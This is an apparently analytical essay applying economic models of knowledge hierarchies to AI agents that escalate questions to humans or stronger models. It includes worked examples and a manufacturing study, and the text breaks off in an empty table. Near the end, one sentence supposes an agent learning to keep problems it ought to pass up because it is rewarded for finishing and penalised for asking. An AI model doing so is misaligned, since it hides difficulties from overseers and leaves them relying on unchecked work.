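# Knowledge hierarchies and escalation when communication becomes cheap

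## Asking for help at work: the terms and the question

In a knowledge hierarchy, whoever first meets a problem solves it if it is common and otherwise passes it to someone who knows more. The economist Luis Garicano published the standard model of such hierarchies, which describes people in firms, in his 2000 paper "Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production". The same division of work now appears between people and AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use tools to carry out a task over many steps.

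*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example set in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. An agent building a daily sales report has to assign each sale to a day, but its instructions don't specify which time zone defines the business day. The agent can guess, for example by using the head office's time zone. It can look for the answer in old reports or the company's code. Or it can ask the person who gave it the task. That person is busy, and a second agent has stopped at the same moment to ask them whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

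Guessing takes no extra effort at the time but can waste a lot of work later. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. To measure the effect of such delays, they removed one piece of information from each task and gave it to the agent at a chosen point in its work. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, agents that never learned a missing goal solved 40% of the tasks in at least one of three tries. Agents that learned it a tenth of the way through solved 78%, compared with 80% for agents that had full instructions from the start. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. A missing data source was less urgent, and supplying it still helped a little at about the halfway point. The samples are small, with between 5 and 28 pairs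 of task and model for each kind of information, but the drop for goals is steep.

Economic models of asking for help tend to leave out guessing. Wang and colleagues state that their agents never act on a guess; they search, ask, or work on the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. Garicano's workers don't guess either, and produce nothing until they know the solution or someone supplies it. This is a strong assumption for a language model, which can nearly always produce something.

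### Management by exception

Large firms practised management by exception long before anyone modelled it. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said in 1924 that he worked on exceptions and that routine details never reached him. Garicano's paper gives the example of a machinist, a mechanical supervisor and a production engineer. The machinist deals with the ordinary problems of his machine. He takes the ones he can't fix to the supervisor, and those the supervisor can't fix go to the engineer.

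The machinist, supervisor and engineer illustrate most of the vocabulary. The machinist is the *worker*, the person or AI agent who meets the problem first. The supervisor and the engineer are *problem solvers*, who answer what workers pass up. A problem solver can be a boss, an expert colleague, or a stronger language model to which a weaker one sends its hard cases. An *exception* is a problem too rare or too hard for the level that meets it first, so the same fault can be an exception for the machinist and routine for the supervisor. *Escalation* is passing a problem or decision up instead of settling it oneself.

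*Autonomy* is the share of problems that a worker settles without asking for help. A machinist who clears nine out of ten stoppages alone has an autonomy of 90%, even if a supervisor watches him closely. Other writers use the word differently. For example, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. That time can increase because the tasks get longer, even if the agent settles the same share of problems alone.

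*Span of control* is the number of workers that one problem solver can serve. It depends on how often the workers ask for help and how long each answer takes. A supervisor can serve far more machinists if each brings one question a day than if each brings ten.

The case for the arrangement is that an engineer can use the same knowledge any number of times but has only so many hours in which to use it. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a survey of the research that followed Garicano's paper, describes the hierarchy as a way around that limit, because people who know less do the routine work and leave the hard cases to the expert. Teaching everybody everything would also work, but it would be enormously expensive. The survey quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's line that "Direction substitutes for education". For example, a supervisor can tell a machinist how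 to deal with an unusual fault, so the machinist never has to study it.

Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, trace an older formal version of management by exception to Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's theory of teams. In that theory, everybody acts alone in normal conditions, and when one member sees something abnormal, the whole team holds an emergency meeting at a fixed cost. An event is exceptional if somebody has put its signal on a list of alarming signals beforehand. Garicano's version has no such list, and a problem is exceptional when the person looking at it doesn't know the solution.

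The machinist often can't tell when only the engineer can help. If he could, he would save everyone time by going straight to her. Much of what an experienced mechanic knows is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to write down, so others find out who has it only by asking. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg say that workers "don't know what they don't know". A worker who can't solve a problem knows only that she lacks the solution. The supervisor or the engineer may have it, or nobody may. So she asks people in turn, and each attempt takes up the other person's time, even if that person can't help. A ladder reduces these wasted attempts by starting with the person most likely to know.

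An escalation ladder is much less useful when someone has labelled who knows what. *A2H* (2026), a proposal for a standard way for agents to contact humans, gives an example in which an agent investigates a software crash. The logs point to the configuration of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The agent searches a registry for an available person with Kubernetes skills, finds an engineer called Bob, and writes to him on the channel he prefers for urgent matters instead of posting in a general channel. The search is quick because the fault and the person carry the same label, but someone had to write the labels first. If nobody could identify the fault from the logs, the agent would have to go back to trying people in turn.

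### The cost of asking and the cost of knowing

How many problems a worker solves alone depends on two costs. The *cost of asking* is the time a problem solver spends on one question, as a share of the time needed to produce one unit of output. Garicano assumes that the worker loses no time by asking, and that the problem solver loses the same amount whether or not he knows the answer. The *cost of knowing* is the cost of equipping a worker or a problem solver to handle one more kind of problem. For the machinist, this is mainly the cost of training.

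When an AI agent asks a human a question, the burden is mainly on that person's time and attention. Wang and colleagues divide this burden into the interruption when a question arrives, the time the person spends answering, and the delay to every unfinished task. They tested their model with four purchasing agents who shared one manager. None of the agents knew the latest delivery date the manager would accept. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol acted as the agents, and a script acted as the manager, who could answer one question at a time.

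When the manager was always available and searching the records had a high cost, the lowest-cost policy was to ask all four questions and search for nothing. When he was available only a quarter of the time, agents following the policy that accounted for the queue searched more and asked three questions on average. Under a policy that considered each agent separately, they still asked all four, and the average cost was higher. The difference varied widely across the ten batches of tasks in that setting, though the authors' calculations predict a gap of about the same size. In Garicano's model, every question takes the same amount of the problem solver's time. Here, a question also delayed anyone else waiting for the manager, so whether it was worth asking could depend on how busy he was.

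It is easy to mistake the cost of sending a question for the cost of asking in this sense. An agent can write a clear, polite question in a second or two. The person at the other end still has to stop what she is doing, recall what the task was about, and think. A tool that makes questions easier to send does nothing for her unless it also makes them easier to answer, by attaching the relevant file, for instance, or offering two buttons in place of a blank box. (If a stronger model answers the questions, its computing takes the place of her time, and the cost may be far lower.)

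The cost of knowing has more parts for an agent than for a machinist. It includes training the underlying model, the documents the agent can read, the tools it uses to look things up, and the computing those lookups require. Unlike the cost of a machinist's training, some of this cost recurs with every task, because the agent has to reread the documents and repeat the search. But a firm can give a second copy of the agent the same documents for almost nothing, whereas it has to pay for training again when it adds a second machinist.

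Documents also make the two costs harder to separate. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes an agent that helps support staff deal with incidents using runbooks, which are written procedures for known problems. When the runbooks lack something, the agent asks the human operator for it, and the operator guides what the system learns. One interruption can then spare the operator the same question later. Garicano's model excludes this possibility because the same problem never comes up twice in it, so an answer teaches the worker nothing he can reuse.

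### Three reasons to escalate

An agent may stop because it doesn't know how to do something, because it doesn't know what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants, or because it knows both but the decision isn't its to make. A machinist, for example, may be unable to find a fault, may not know whether the customer would rather have the part quickly or have it flawless, or may be sure that the line should stop but have no right to stop it.

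Anthropic has published figures on why Claude Code stops on its own. They come from a sample of 500,000 completed turns, which Claude sorted into categories. In 35% of cases, it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 21%, to gather diagnostic information or test results. Vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13%, missing credentials or access for 12%, and the need for approval before an action for 11%.

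Anthropic didn't sort these categories by the three reasons, and the two don't match exactly. The diagnostics seem to reflect missing knowledge, the vague requests missing preferences, and the credentials and approvals, 23% between them, missing authority. The biggest category is harder to place, because an agent that offers two designs may be unable to tell which would work, or it may see that both would work and leave the choice to the user, who has to live with the result. On any reading, a large share of the stops have little to do with not knowing how to do the job.

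Garicano's model addresses the first reason. Garicano and Prat divide organisational difficulties into those that arise because people pursue different objectives and those that would remain even if everyone wanted the same thing, because talking, reading and thinking take time and energy. Knowledge hierarchies concern the second kind. Everyone in the model wants the same output, every problem has a solution that somebody could learn, and whoever learns it is free to apply it. The machinist goes to the engineer because the engineer knows more, not to get permission. The model also doesn't cover an agent that conceals a problem because it has a different goal.

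A stronger model can answer a question about how to fix a fault, but it can't grant access to a customer's account, and it can only guess whether the user prefers speed to polish. More training helps with the first kind of question but doesn't change an approval rule. Preferences are somewhere in between, since people can write some of them down. The time zone in the sales report is a company preference, but once someone records it, it becomes a fact that an agent can look up. The reasoning behind knowledge hierarchies may also apply to stable preferences that come up often enough to be worth recording.

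Within those limits, the question for the model and the cases is whether easier communication makes agents more or less autonomous. A worker who can get answers with almost no effort has little reason to learn, so one would expect the worker to ask more and solve fewer problems alone. But whatever makes asking easier usually brings other changes, which can reduce the need to ask. The network that lets a worker ask an expert also gives the worker access to the manual. Answers can go into a runbook for later use. A better language model can answer the worker's questions, or it can replace the worker and need to ask fewer questions itself.

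## Garicano's model: what workers learn and what they pass up

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, treats a firm as a group of people who have to decide what each of them will learn and whom each will ask. In his model, workers become less autonomous when asking gets easier and more autonomous when learning gets easier. We can also use the model to calculate how large these effects are. In the example worked through below, a firm cuts the time needed to answer a question by more than three quarters but still needs almost three quarters of its problem solvers, because workers ask far more questions.

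### A worker with nobody to ask

A machinist who works alone meets one problem in each unit of time. He produces one unit of output if he knows the solution and nothing if he doesn't.

In Garicano's model, the kinds of problem a worker might meet lie along a line, from most to least common, and his knowledge covers those from the start of the line to point z. The function f(z) gives the frequency of problems at z, so it falls as z grows. F(z) is the share of all problems that lie between the start and z. Learning costs c per unit of length, so a rare problem costs as much to learn as a common one. The worker has to learn before he knows which problems he will meet.

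His output, net of what he spends on learning, is F(z) − cz. The next kind of problem is worth learning if it comes up often enough to repay its cost, so he stops where

f(z) = c

Past that point there are plenty of problems he could learn to solve, but they are too rare to be worth it.

Getting numbers out of the model requires a specific shape for f. A convenient one is the exponential density, f(z) = λe^(−λz), where λ is the predictability of the work. When λ is high, common problems make up most of those that arise, so a worker can solve most of them with little knowledge. A worker whose knowledge reaches z can't solve a share e^(−λz) of his problems. At the point where the lone machinist stops learning, this share equals c/λ, which is the net cost of knowing, k. With this density, k is therefore the share of problems that a worker with nobody to ask would leave unsolved.

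If k is 0.2, the lone machinist learns to solve the most common 80% of problems. Learning to do so uses up the equivalent of 0.32 units of output, which leaves him with 0.48.

### Adding people who answer questions

Now suppose the machinist can ask for help, and let h be the time each question takes the person asked. Garicano assumes that h is less than 1, because someone who explains a solution doesn't also have to carry it out. A question takes just as long when the person asked doesn't know the answer, so sending every question straight to the top wastes time. If everybody first consulted an engineer who specialised in rare faults, she would spend most of her day on common faults that she had never learned to fix.

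The firm decides how many groups to have, how many people to put in each, what its members learn, and in what order people ask one another for help. It makes these choices to maximize output per person after learning costs. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg list four features that the best arrangement always has.

People specialise, and each person either produces or answers questions. Suppose two people each spend half the day at a machine and half answering questions about rare faults. Both have to learn the rare faults. If one does all the machine work and the other answers all the questions, they work the same hours in total, but only one has to learn the rare faults. Everyone who produces also learns the same things.

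In the model, workers at different levels have no knowledge in common. A supervisor hears only about the faults her machinists couldn't fix, so the firm saves money by not teaching her about the ones they can. Many real supervisors started out as machinists and know the whole job, which helps them check other people's work. Supervisors in the model don't need to check, because a worker who knows a solution always applies it correctly.

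Workers learn the common problems, and problem solvers learn the exceptions. The proof works by swapping what they know. Suppose instead that a workshop's machinists can fix a cracked bearing, which comes up in 5 of every 1,000 jobs, and their supervisor can fix a jammed feed, which comes up in 50. She then answers 50 questions per 1,000 jobs. Now let the machinists learn about feeds and the supervisor about bearings. Everybody has learned as much as before, and the workshop can solve the same problems, but she answers only 5 questions. This saves 45h of her time, where h is the time she spends on each question. The firm can repeat the swap until nobody knows a rarer problem than the person they ask. The same reasoning applies at higher levels, which is why people pass questions up one level at a time.

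The firm is shaped like a pyramid because each level handles only the problems that no one below it could solve, and so has less work than the level below. Answering a question also takes less time than producing a unit of output, which further reduces the number of first-level problem solvers relative to workers.

### How much a worker should learn when he can ask

The lone machinist compared the cost of learning with the output he would otherwise lose. Inside a firm, he doesn't lose that output because someone else will solve the problem, so his learning saves other people's time instead.

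Suppose the firm teaches every worker one more small slice of problems, at a cost of c per worker. The workers then ask less often, which frees some of the problem solvers' time, and the problem solvers no longer have to learn that slice themselves. It pays to go on teaching workers until the cost equals these two savings:

c = h · f(z₀) · (w + cz₁) + h · p · c

Here z₀ is how far the workers' knowledge reaches, p is the share of problems they pass up, z₁ is the amount each problem solver learns, and w is the value of one person's time. A problem solver costs the firm w + cz₁ for her time and learning. The first term on the right is therefore the value of the questions avoided. The second is the value of the learning avoided, because the firm has hp first-level problem solvers for each worker.

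With the exponential density, f(z₀) equals λp. Putting this in and dividing by c gives

1 = hp · [1 + (w + cz₁)/k]

Each worker takes up hp of a problem solver's time, so one problem solver can serve 1/(hp) workers. This is the span of control, s. It follows that workers pass up a share

p = 1/(hs)

and that the expression in square brackets is equal to s.

To find s itself, it helps that the exponential density keeps its shape. If you take away the commonest problems, the frequencies of those that remain fall off in the same way as before. Each level of problem solvers thus faces the same decision as the level below. They all learn the same amount, and each level has s times as many people as the one above it. A worker therefore needs 1/s + 1/s² + 1/s³ and so on problem solvers behind him, which adds up to

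1/(s − 1)

With all of these people to call on, he gets every problem solved in the end and produces one unit. That unit has to pay for everybody's time and learning:

1 = w + cz₀ + (w + cz₁)/(s − 1)

The last term is just k, because the expression in square brackets above was equal to s. Workers have to spend k ln(hs) on learning if they are to pass up only a share 1/(hs) of their problems. Each problem solver passes up 1/s of the questions she gets, for which she spends k ln s on learning. Once these are in place, most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

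s = 1/k − ln h

The term 1/k usually accounts for most of the span. When knowledge is easier to acquire, workers learn more and ask less, so each problem solver can serve more of them. The term −ln h is zero when h is 1 and grows slowly as asking gets easier. Halving h adds only about 0.7 workers to the span, whatever the value of k.

When h = 1, explaining a solution takes as long as producing a unit of output. In the model, workers then pass up a share k of problems, the same share that the lone machinist left unsolved, and net output per person equals his. The hierarchy therefore outperforms people working alone only when h is below 1.

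### A worked example

The table gives the results for several values of k and h. The first three rows keep k at 0.2 and make asking cheaper.

| k | h | Span of control | Share passed up | Problem solvers per worker | Net output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 22% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 35% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 76% | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10.7 | 19% | 0.10 | 0.73 |
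| 0.1 | 0.25 | 11.4 | 35% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 63% | 0.46 | 0.41 |

In the second row, a firm with 1,000 workers would solve 649 of every 1,000 problems at the worker level and pass up 351. The first level of problem solvers, about 176 people, solves all but 62 of these. A second level of 31 people leaves 11 unsolved, a third level of 5 leaves 2, and the fourth level is one person. In principle the levels continue forever, since a problem that was worth passing up once is worth passing up again, but in practice they stop when the next level would need less than one person.

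When h falls from 0.9 to 0.2, each question takes 78% less of a problem solver's time, but the firm needs only 27% fewer problem solvers because workers ask about three and a half times as often. The share of problems that workers solve themselves drops from 78% to 24%. They know very little, but they are still worth employing because somebody has to carry out the solutions. Net output per person rises by half, because the firm no longer pays to teach hundreds of people things that they can quickly find out from a few.

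If asking takes even less time, workers eventually stop learning altogether. With k at 0.2, this happens when h falls to about 0.144, where the formula for the share of problems passed up gives 100%. Below that, the formulas no longer hold, because a worker can't pass up more than all of his problems. He takes every problem to a problem solver, who can serve 1/h workers, or ten at h = 0.1.

Cheaper knowledge gives workers more autonomy, whereas cheaper communication gives them less. With h at 0.5, cutting k from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the share of problems passed up from 35% to about 19%, so each problem solver can serve nearly twice as many workers. Cheaper knowledge and cheaper communication both raise output, so when a new technology makes a firm more productive, its workers could be gaining or losing autonomy. You'd have to know how often they ask for help to tell which.

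### Why the ratio of the two costs matters

The share passed up can also be written as

p = (k/h) / (1 − k ln h)

When k is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the share is close to k/h. At k = 0.05 and h = 0.5, for instance, this approximation gives 10%, and the exact figure is 9.7%. The approximation becomes less accurate as k rises and h falls. At k = 0.2 and h = 0.2, it gives 100%, while the exact figure is 76%.

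So a worker's autonomy depends mainly on the cost of knowledge relative to the cost of asking. In the fifth row of the table, both costs are half those in the second row, and workers still pass up 35% of their problems. The match is exact for these numbers and approximate in general. But the span of control has doubled, and the firm needs fewer than half as many problem solvers for each worker. Someone who measured only how often workers asked for help would miss these changes.

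In the model, harder work is work that is less predictable. If λ halves and the cost of a lesson stays the same, k doubles, because each lesson covers a smaller share of the problems that come up. In the last row of the table, k rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Workers pass up 63% of problems instead of 35%, and the firm needs more than twice as many problem solvers. But hard problems probably also take longer to answer. If h rose from 0.5 to 0.9 at the same time, workers would learn more to save their problem solvers' time and would pass up only 43% of problems. The firm would still need more problem solvers per worker than at h = 0.5.

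The effect of easier asking on how many levels a problem passes through, and how long it takes, is less clear. Workers solve less themselves, so they pass more problems up, but each problem solver knows more and solves a larger share of those that reach her. In the first three rows of the table, the average number of times someone passes a problem up rises from 0.27 to 0.43 to 0.89, while the time problem solvers spend per problem falls from 0.24 to 0.21 to 0.18. Easier asking therefore shortens the delay if most of it comes from answering, but lengthens it if most of it comes from waiting for someone to notice the problem each time it changes hands.

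When work is harder, workers leave more problems unsolved, which is a reason to add a level. But people at that level would have to learn more for each problem they solved, and the firm might prefer to give up on the rarest problems. In the exponential case, the firm never gives up, because the hierarchy has no last level. With other densities, people stop asking once it is unlikely enough that anyone knows the answer, and a firm doing harder work could have more levels or fewer.

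### What the model predicts for AI agents

An AI agent with a cheap language model and few documents corresponds to a worker with a small z₀. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* describes how such an agent can consult a stronger model. A smaller model, Sonnet or Haiku, carries out the whole task. When it reaches a decision it can't reasonably solve, it asks the larger Opus, which reads the shared context and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. Opus never uses tools or writes anything for the user. The same split between answering and producing keeps h below 1 in Garicano's model, where h includes the time the advisor takes to read the context even if it has nothing useful to offer. Anthropic contrasts this with the more common pattern, in which a large model divides the work among smaller ones. The company promises close to Opus's intelligence at close to Sonnet's cost. This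 is a vendor's claim about its own product, but Garicano's model would lead us to expect this kind of gain when most decisions are routine.

For a firm that can redesign its agents when costs change, the model makes five predictions:

- When asking becomes cheaper, the firm should equip its agents with less knowledge, and they should escalate a larger share of problems. Each problem solver should serve slightly more agents than before, though nowhere near as many more as the fall in h would suggest.
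- When asking becomes dearer, the firm should equip its agents with more knowledge, and they should settle more problems alone.
- When knowledge becomes cheaper, agents should escalate less, and each problem solver should serve many more of them.
- When tasks become harder, agents should escalate more and each problem solver should serve fewer of them. If the answers also take longer to give, the rise in escalation should be smaller and could disappear.
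- When both costs fall together, autonomy should follow the ratio. Agents should become more autonomous if knowledge gets cheaper faster than asking does, and less autonomous if asking gets cheaper faster. The span of control should widen either way.

The prediction for a higher h may apply more often than it seems, because h is the time it takes to answer a question as a share of the time it takes to do the work. If an agent needs an hour for a task and a person needs six minutes to answer a question about it, h is 0.1. If a new version of the agent does the same task in ten minutes and the person still takes six minutes to answer, h rises to 0.6. With k at 0.2, the best design would then change from an agent that asks about everything to one that asks about 30% of problems. If the agent finishes the task in less time than the person takes to answer, h is above 1, and in the basic model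 having no hierarchy would be better.

That conclusion assumes that an hour of the agent's time is worth as much as an hour of the person's. Garicano assumes people are identical before they learn, but a person may know things that no agent could learn. Later versions of the model allow for unequal ability. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano places AI both below the expert and above the less trained worker.

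The prediction about cheaper knowledge assumes that a firm pays c again for every worker it equips, whereas copying documents to more agents costs almost nothing. Workers should therefore have written knowledge even if they seldom need it. The questions they still pass up would then be mostly about tacit knowledge, or about things so rare that looking them up each time isn't worth the computing.

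*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) extends Garicano's framework to firms in which people work with AI that sometimes makes mistakes. When the AI helps the experts, or answers questions in their place, each question takes less of the experts' time and the firm requires less knowledge of its front-line workers, as in the original model. But the newer model suggests that the span of control may narrow before it widens. At first, the less knowledgeable workers send up so many extra problems that the experts need more time in total. Later, the AI saves enough of the experts' time to make up for this. In Garicano's exponential case, the extra questions never outweigh the saving.

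Xu and colleagues get a different result when the AI does the workers' tasks for them. The firm hires fewer workers but wants them to know more, so that they can check the AI's output and keep costly questions away from the experts. Whether AI lowers or raises the knowledge a firm wants its workers to have therefore depends on where in the hierarchy the firm uses it. These results are theoretical, and Xu and colleagues offer them as a possible explanation for employment patterns that other researchers have found.

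### Choosing what an agent knows and choosing when it asks

All five predictions concern how a firm designs and equips its agents, not how an existing agent will respond if sending questions becomes easier. In Garicano's model, a worker asks about exactly the problems he can't solve, so if his knowledge stays the same, he asks as often when h is 0.2 as when it is 0.5.

When h falls, each answer takes less time. Suppose a firm has equipped its agents for k = 0.2 and h = 0.5, so that they pass up 35% of problems. If h then falls to 0.2 and the firm leaves the agents as they are, they still pass up 35%, but each problem solver can serve about 14 of them instead of 5.7. Net output per head rises from 0.59 to 0.70. If the firm then redesigns everything for the lower h, its agents will know less and pass up 76% of problems, the span will fall to 6.6, and output will reach 0.74. More than two thirds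 of the total gain comes from the time saved on questions the agents were already passing up. In the short run, a lower h should therefore give problem solvers spare time. The agents' autonomy will fall later, if at all, when someone decides that a smaller model is good enough.

An agent that is able to guess can change its behaviour straight away. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works out when a junior agent should hand a task over to a more reliable senior one. The junior keeps an estimate, b, of the probability that it will get the task right if it carries on alone. In the simplest version, it compares handing over now with finishing by itself, and it should hand over if

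b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here q is the probability that the senior gets the task right, γ is the cost of escalating, L is the loss from a wrong answer, and (T − t)κ is the junior's remaining cost of finishing the task.

If a wrong answer costs 100, escalating costs 20, and the senior is right 95% of the time, a junior at its last step should escalate when its estimated chance of being right is below 75%. If escalating costs 5, that threshold rises to 90%. The threshold is higher earlier in the task, because finishing alone would use more computing. At the lower escalation cost, the junior hands over tasks it would otherwise have attempted, including many it would have got right. Its autonomy falls even though it knows as much as before.

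Cheaper questions might thus make an agent escalate more for two reasons: its designers may give it less knowledge, or it may be less willing to risk acting on the knowledge it has. An experimenter who changes the price of a question but keeps the same language model can observe only the second effect. Garicano's model is about the first. The two are easy to confuse in data from real firms, since a company may change both its agents' language model and the rules for when they ask in the same month.

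### Assumptions behind the results

In Garicano's model, workers always know when they lack a solution, but language models often don't. Xu and colleagues point out that a wrong answer from generative AI looks just like a right one to anyone without expertise in the subject. Suppose an agent should pass up 35% of its problems but fails to recognize a fifth of those. It will pass up 28% of its problems and give wrong answers to another 7%. If you measure autonomy by the share of problems the agent doesn't pass up, these wrong answers raise it from 65% to 72%.

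Errors of this kind also undermine the rule that different levels should have no knowledge in common, because somebody has to know the routine work well enough to check it. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, a page of instructions for its coding agent, partly allows for this. The agent consults the stronger model when it gets stuck on a recurring error, as a machinist would. It also consults that model before it commits to an approach and before it declares a task finished, when it may not know that anything is wrong. Garicano's worker would have no reason to ask at those moments.

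Because no problem comes up twice in the model, workers can't reuse an answer. If an agent can store answers and reuse them, it learns by asking, so a lower h also makes knowledge easier to acquire. The agent might then ask more in its first weeks and less afterward, which would reverse the long-run prediction about easier asking.

The model also leaves out queues. Its formula for the span keeps the problem solver busy every minute, as though each question arrived just as she finished the last, but real questions arrive in clumps. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, questions arrive at random and vary in length. If the person answering them is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is nine times the average time needed to answer a question, and at 100% the queue grows without limit. A firm that cares about speed therefore has to give its problem solvers some slack, so each can serve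 fewer workers than the formula allows. *Queues and Hierarchies* (2001) builds delay into a model of this type. Giving most tasks to less skilled workers saves money, but tasks that have to pass through several levels take longer, and the best hierarchy balances the savings against the delay.

Finally, workers in the model share the firm's aims, so they never keep a problem they should pass on. In *Referrals*, Garicano and Santos (2004) show why people who work for themselves may do so. A lawyer who has looked into an injury claim knows more about its value than the specialist he might send it to. If the specialist pays a fixed fee for each referral, the lawyer is tempted to pass on the weak claims and keep the good ones, even those he isn't qualified to handle. Sharing the income from the case makes him more willing to refer it, but gives each of them less reason to work hard on it. Partnerships,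 in which lawyers agree beforehand who gets which cases and how to divide the revenue, can support referrals that the open market can't. An AI agent collects no fees, but it could learn to hold on to problems in much the same way if its developers reward it for finishing tasks and penalize it for every question.

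## Manufacturers that installed networks and databases

A firm that connects its plants to a computer network often buys databases and design software in the same few years, so it is hard to separate the effects of easier communication from those of easier access to information. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, studied the two kinds of technology separately, using data on manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. Their first example is the ambassador, who once decided matters of war and peace because he could hardly consult anyone at home, and who now mostly speaks for the foreign ministry. Their second is the nurse, who now diagnoses many complaints that used to need a doctor. They argue that easier communication took decisions away from ambassadors and that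 easier access to information gave decisions to nurses.

### A rule for two levels

The model is a simpler version of Garicano's, with only two levels, workers and managers. The firm has to solve every problem, so the managers learn everything, including what the workers already know. A manager costs the firm her training, c_m, plus her wage, w_m. Training a worker costs c_w per unit of length along the line of problems.

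Suppose the firm teaches its workers one more kind of problem, which comes up with frequency f. Each worker costs c_w more to train and asks f fewer questions, each of which would have taken h of a manager's time. The lesson therefore saves hf(c_m + w_m), and a worker should learn a problem when its frequency exceeds

c_w / (h(c_m + w_m))

As in the larger model, the worker learns less when asking gets cheaper and more when his training gets cheaper. A new database may lower managers' training costs too, which alone would be a reason to ask them more. But a manager's wage doesn't fall with her training cost, so her total cost falls by a smaller proportion than the worker's, and he still becomes more autonomous.

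Workers are also more autonomous when their managers are more expensive, because each question they ask costs the firm more. By this rule, an AI agent that escalates questions to a senior engineer should have more knowledge than one that escalates to a stronger language model, if the engineer and the model give equally good answers in the same time.

With the exponential density, workers who follow the rule pass up a share

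p = c_w / (λh(c_m + w_m))

and each of them takes up this much of a manager's time:

hp = c_w / (λ(c_m + w_m))

The cost of asking has dropped out. If the manager needs half as long for each question, workers ask twice as many, and she is exactly as busy as before. (The line of problems in this model ends at 1, and an exponential curve never ends, but the difference is negligible when common problems dominate. At λ = 5, only 0.7% of the curve lies beyond the end.)

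If the net cost of knowing is 0.2 for workers and a manager costs two units of output, workers pass up 20% of their problems when h is 0.5, and one manager can serve ten workers. If h falls to 0.25, they pass up 40%, but a manager can still serve only ten. If h stays at 0.5 but a manager costs four units, workers pass up 10% and she can serve 20.

The firm gains from the quicker answers because it spends as much on managers as before but saves about 0.14 units of output on training each worker. As in the larger model, the manager's workload falls only while the firm keeps its workers' knowledge unchanged, or once h is so low that they already ask about everything, which happens at 0.1 in this example.

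In Garicano's multi-level model of 2000, the span of control widens slightly when h, the time each question takes, falls. An hour of anybody's time is worth the firm's net output per head, which rises as h falls. Problem solvers also learn more, so their time becomes more expensive. It is then worth teaching workers a little more than the lower h alone would justify, so that they use less of the problem solvers' time. Bloom and colleagues hold wages fixed, and their managers know everything from the start, so a manager costs the same whatever h is.

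They don't assume an exponential density either, and they predict only that the effect on the span is ambiguous. It depends on how many more questions workers ask for each lesson the firm drops. If the frequency of problems falls in a straight line to zero, halving h quadruples the number of questions, and each worker takes up twice as much of the manager's time. If there is a long tail of rare problems, the questions less than double and the manager gains some time. A firm deciding how many people should answer its agents' questions therefore needs to know both the time per answer and how quickly the questions multiply when it equips the agents with less knowledge.

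### The plant managers and their technology

In the summer of 2006, 51 interviewers working for the Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics telephoned plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers. The managers didn't know the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about how well the firms were doing. About 45% of the firms they contacted took part. Bloom and colleagues matched the answers to data on technology for about 950 firms. Half of these firms' plants employed 153 people or fewer.

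To measure a plant manager's autonomy, the interviewers asked how much she could invest without authorization from headquarters. They also asked who decided whether to hire a permanent shop-floor worker, who decided whether to introduce a new product, and who made sales and marketing decisions. Bloom and colleagues put the four answers on a common scale and averaged them. To measure workers' autonomy, they asked who set the pace of work and who divided up the tasks. They counted workers as autonomous if they mostly decided both, which was true in only about 8% of firms. The span of control was the number of people who reported directly to the plant manager, typically six or seven.

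None of these questions measures the share of problems that someone settles alone. A plant manager may know which machine to buy and still need a signature from headquarters, so the answers are relevant to the model only to the extent that firms give the right to decide to whoever has the knowledge. The span is also an imperfect match for the one in the model. In a plant with 153 employees, seven of whom report to the manager, most of those seven are probably supervisors, and a machinist's questions may never reach the manager.

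The technology data came from Harte-Hanks, a company that surveyed plants about their hardware and software and sold the results to firms such as IBM and Cisco. Bloom and colleagues used its records for 2000 to 2006 and picked out three technologies:

- Enterprise resource planning (ERP) puts a firm's data on orders, stocks, production, finance and staff into one system. If a fire shuts down a supplier of filters, the manager of an exhaust factory can look up how many filters are left, which customers' orders are most urgent and who else sells filters. ERP should make it cheaper for her to know what to do.
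- Computer-aided design and manufacturing software lets people on the shop floor design a part and program the machines that make it, with less help from engineers and managers. It should make knowing cheaper for workers.
- Leased lines and similar data links connect a firm's sites. They should make asking cheaper at every level, because headquarters can see a problem at a plant and respond without waiting for a fax or a letter.

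An ERP system could also make communication easier, so Bloom and colleagues had questions about its effects added to a 2008 survey of IT managers at 431 German and Polish firms. The managers rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.8 for the statement that ERP gave top management more and better information, and 2.8 for the statement that it sped up communication from top management to employees. The answers about middle managers followed a similar pattern. These results support treating ERP mainly as a technology that makes information easier to get.

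Less evidence shows that a data link lowers h, because the link may only make questions easier to send. If the head of purchasing needs half an hour to study a proposal for a new machine, she needs it whether the proposal comes by post or over the network. The data also omit the hours she would spend travelling to see the plant, which add to the time needed to answer a question.

### How much the technologies mattered

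The table gives estimates from Bloom and colleagues that control for both technologies relevant to each outcome, and for size, industry, country, the share of graduates, computers per employee and whether the firm was multinational. Each coefficient compares a firm that has the technology throughout with one that doesn't have it at all.

| Outcome | Technology | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
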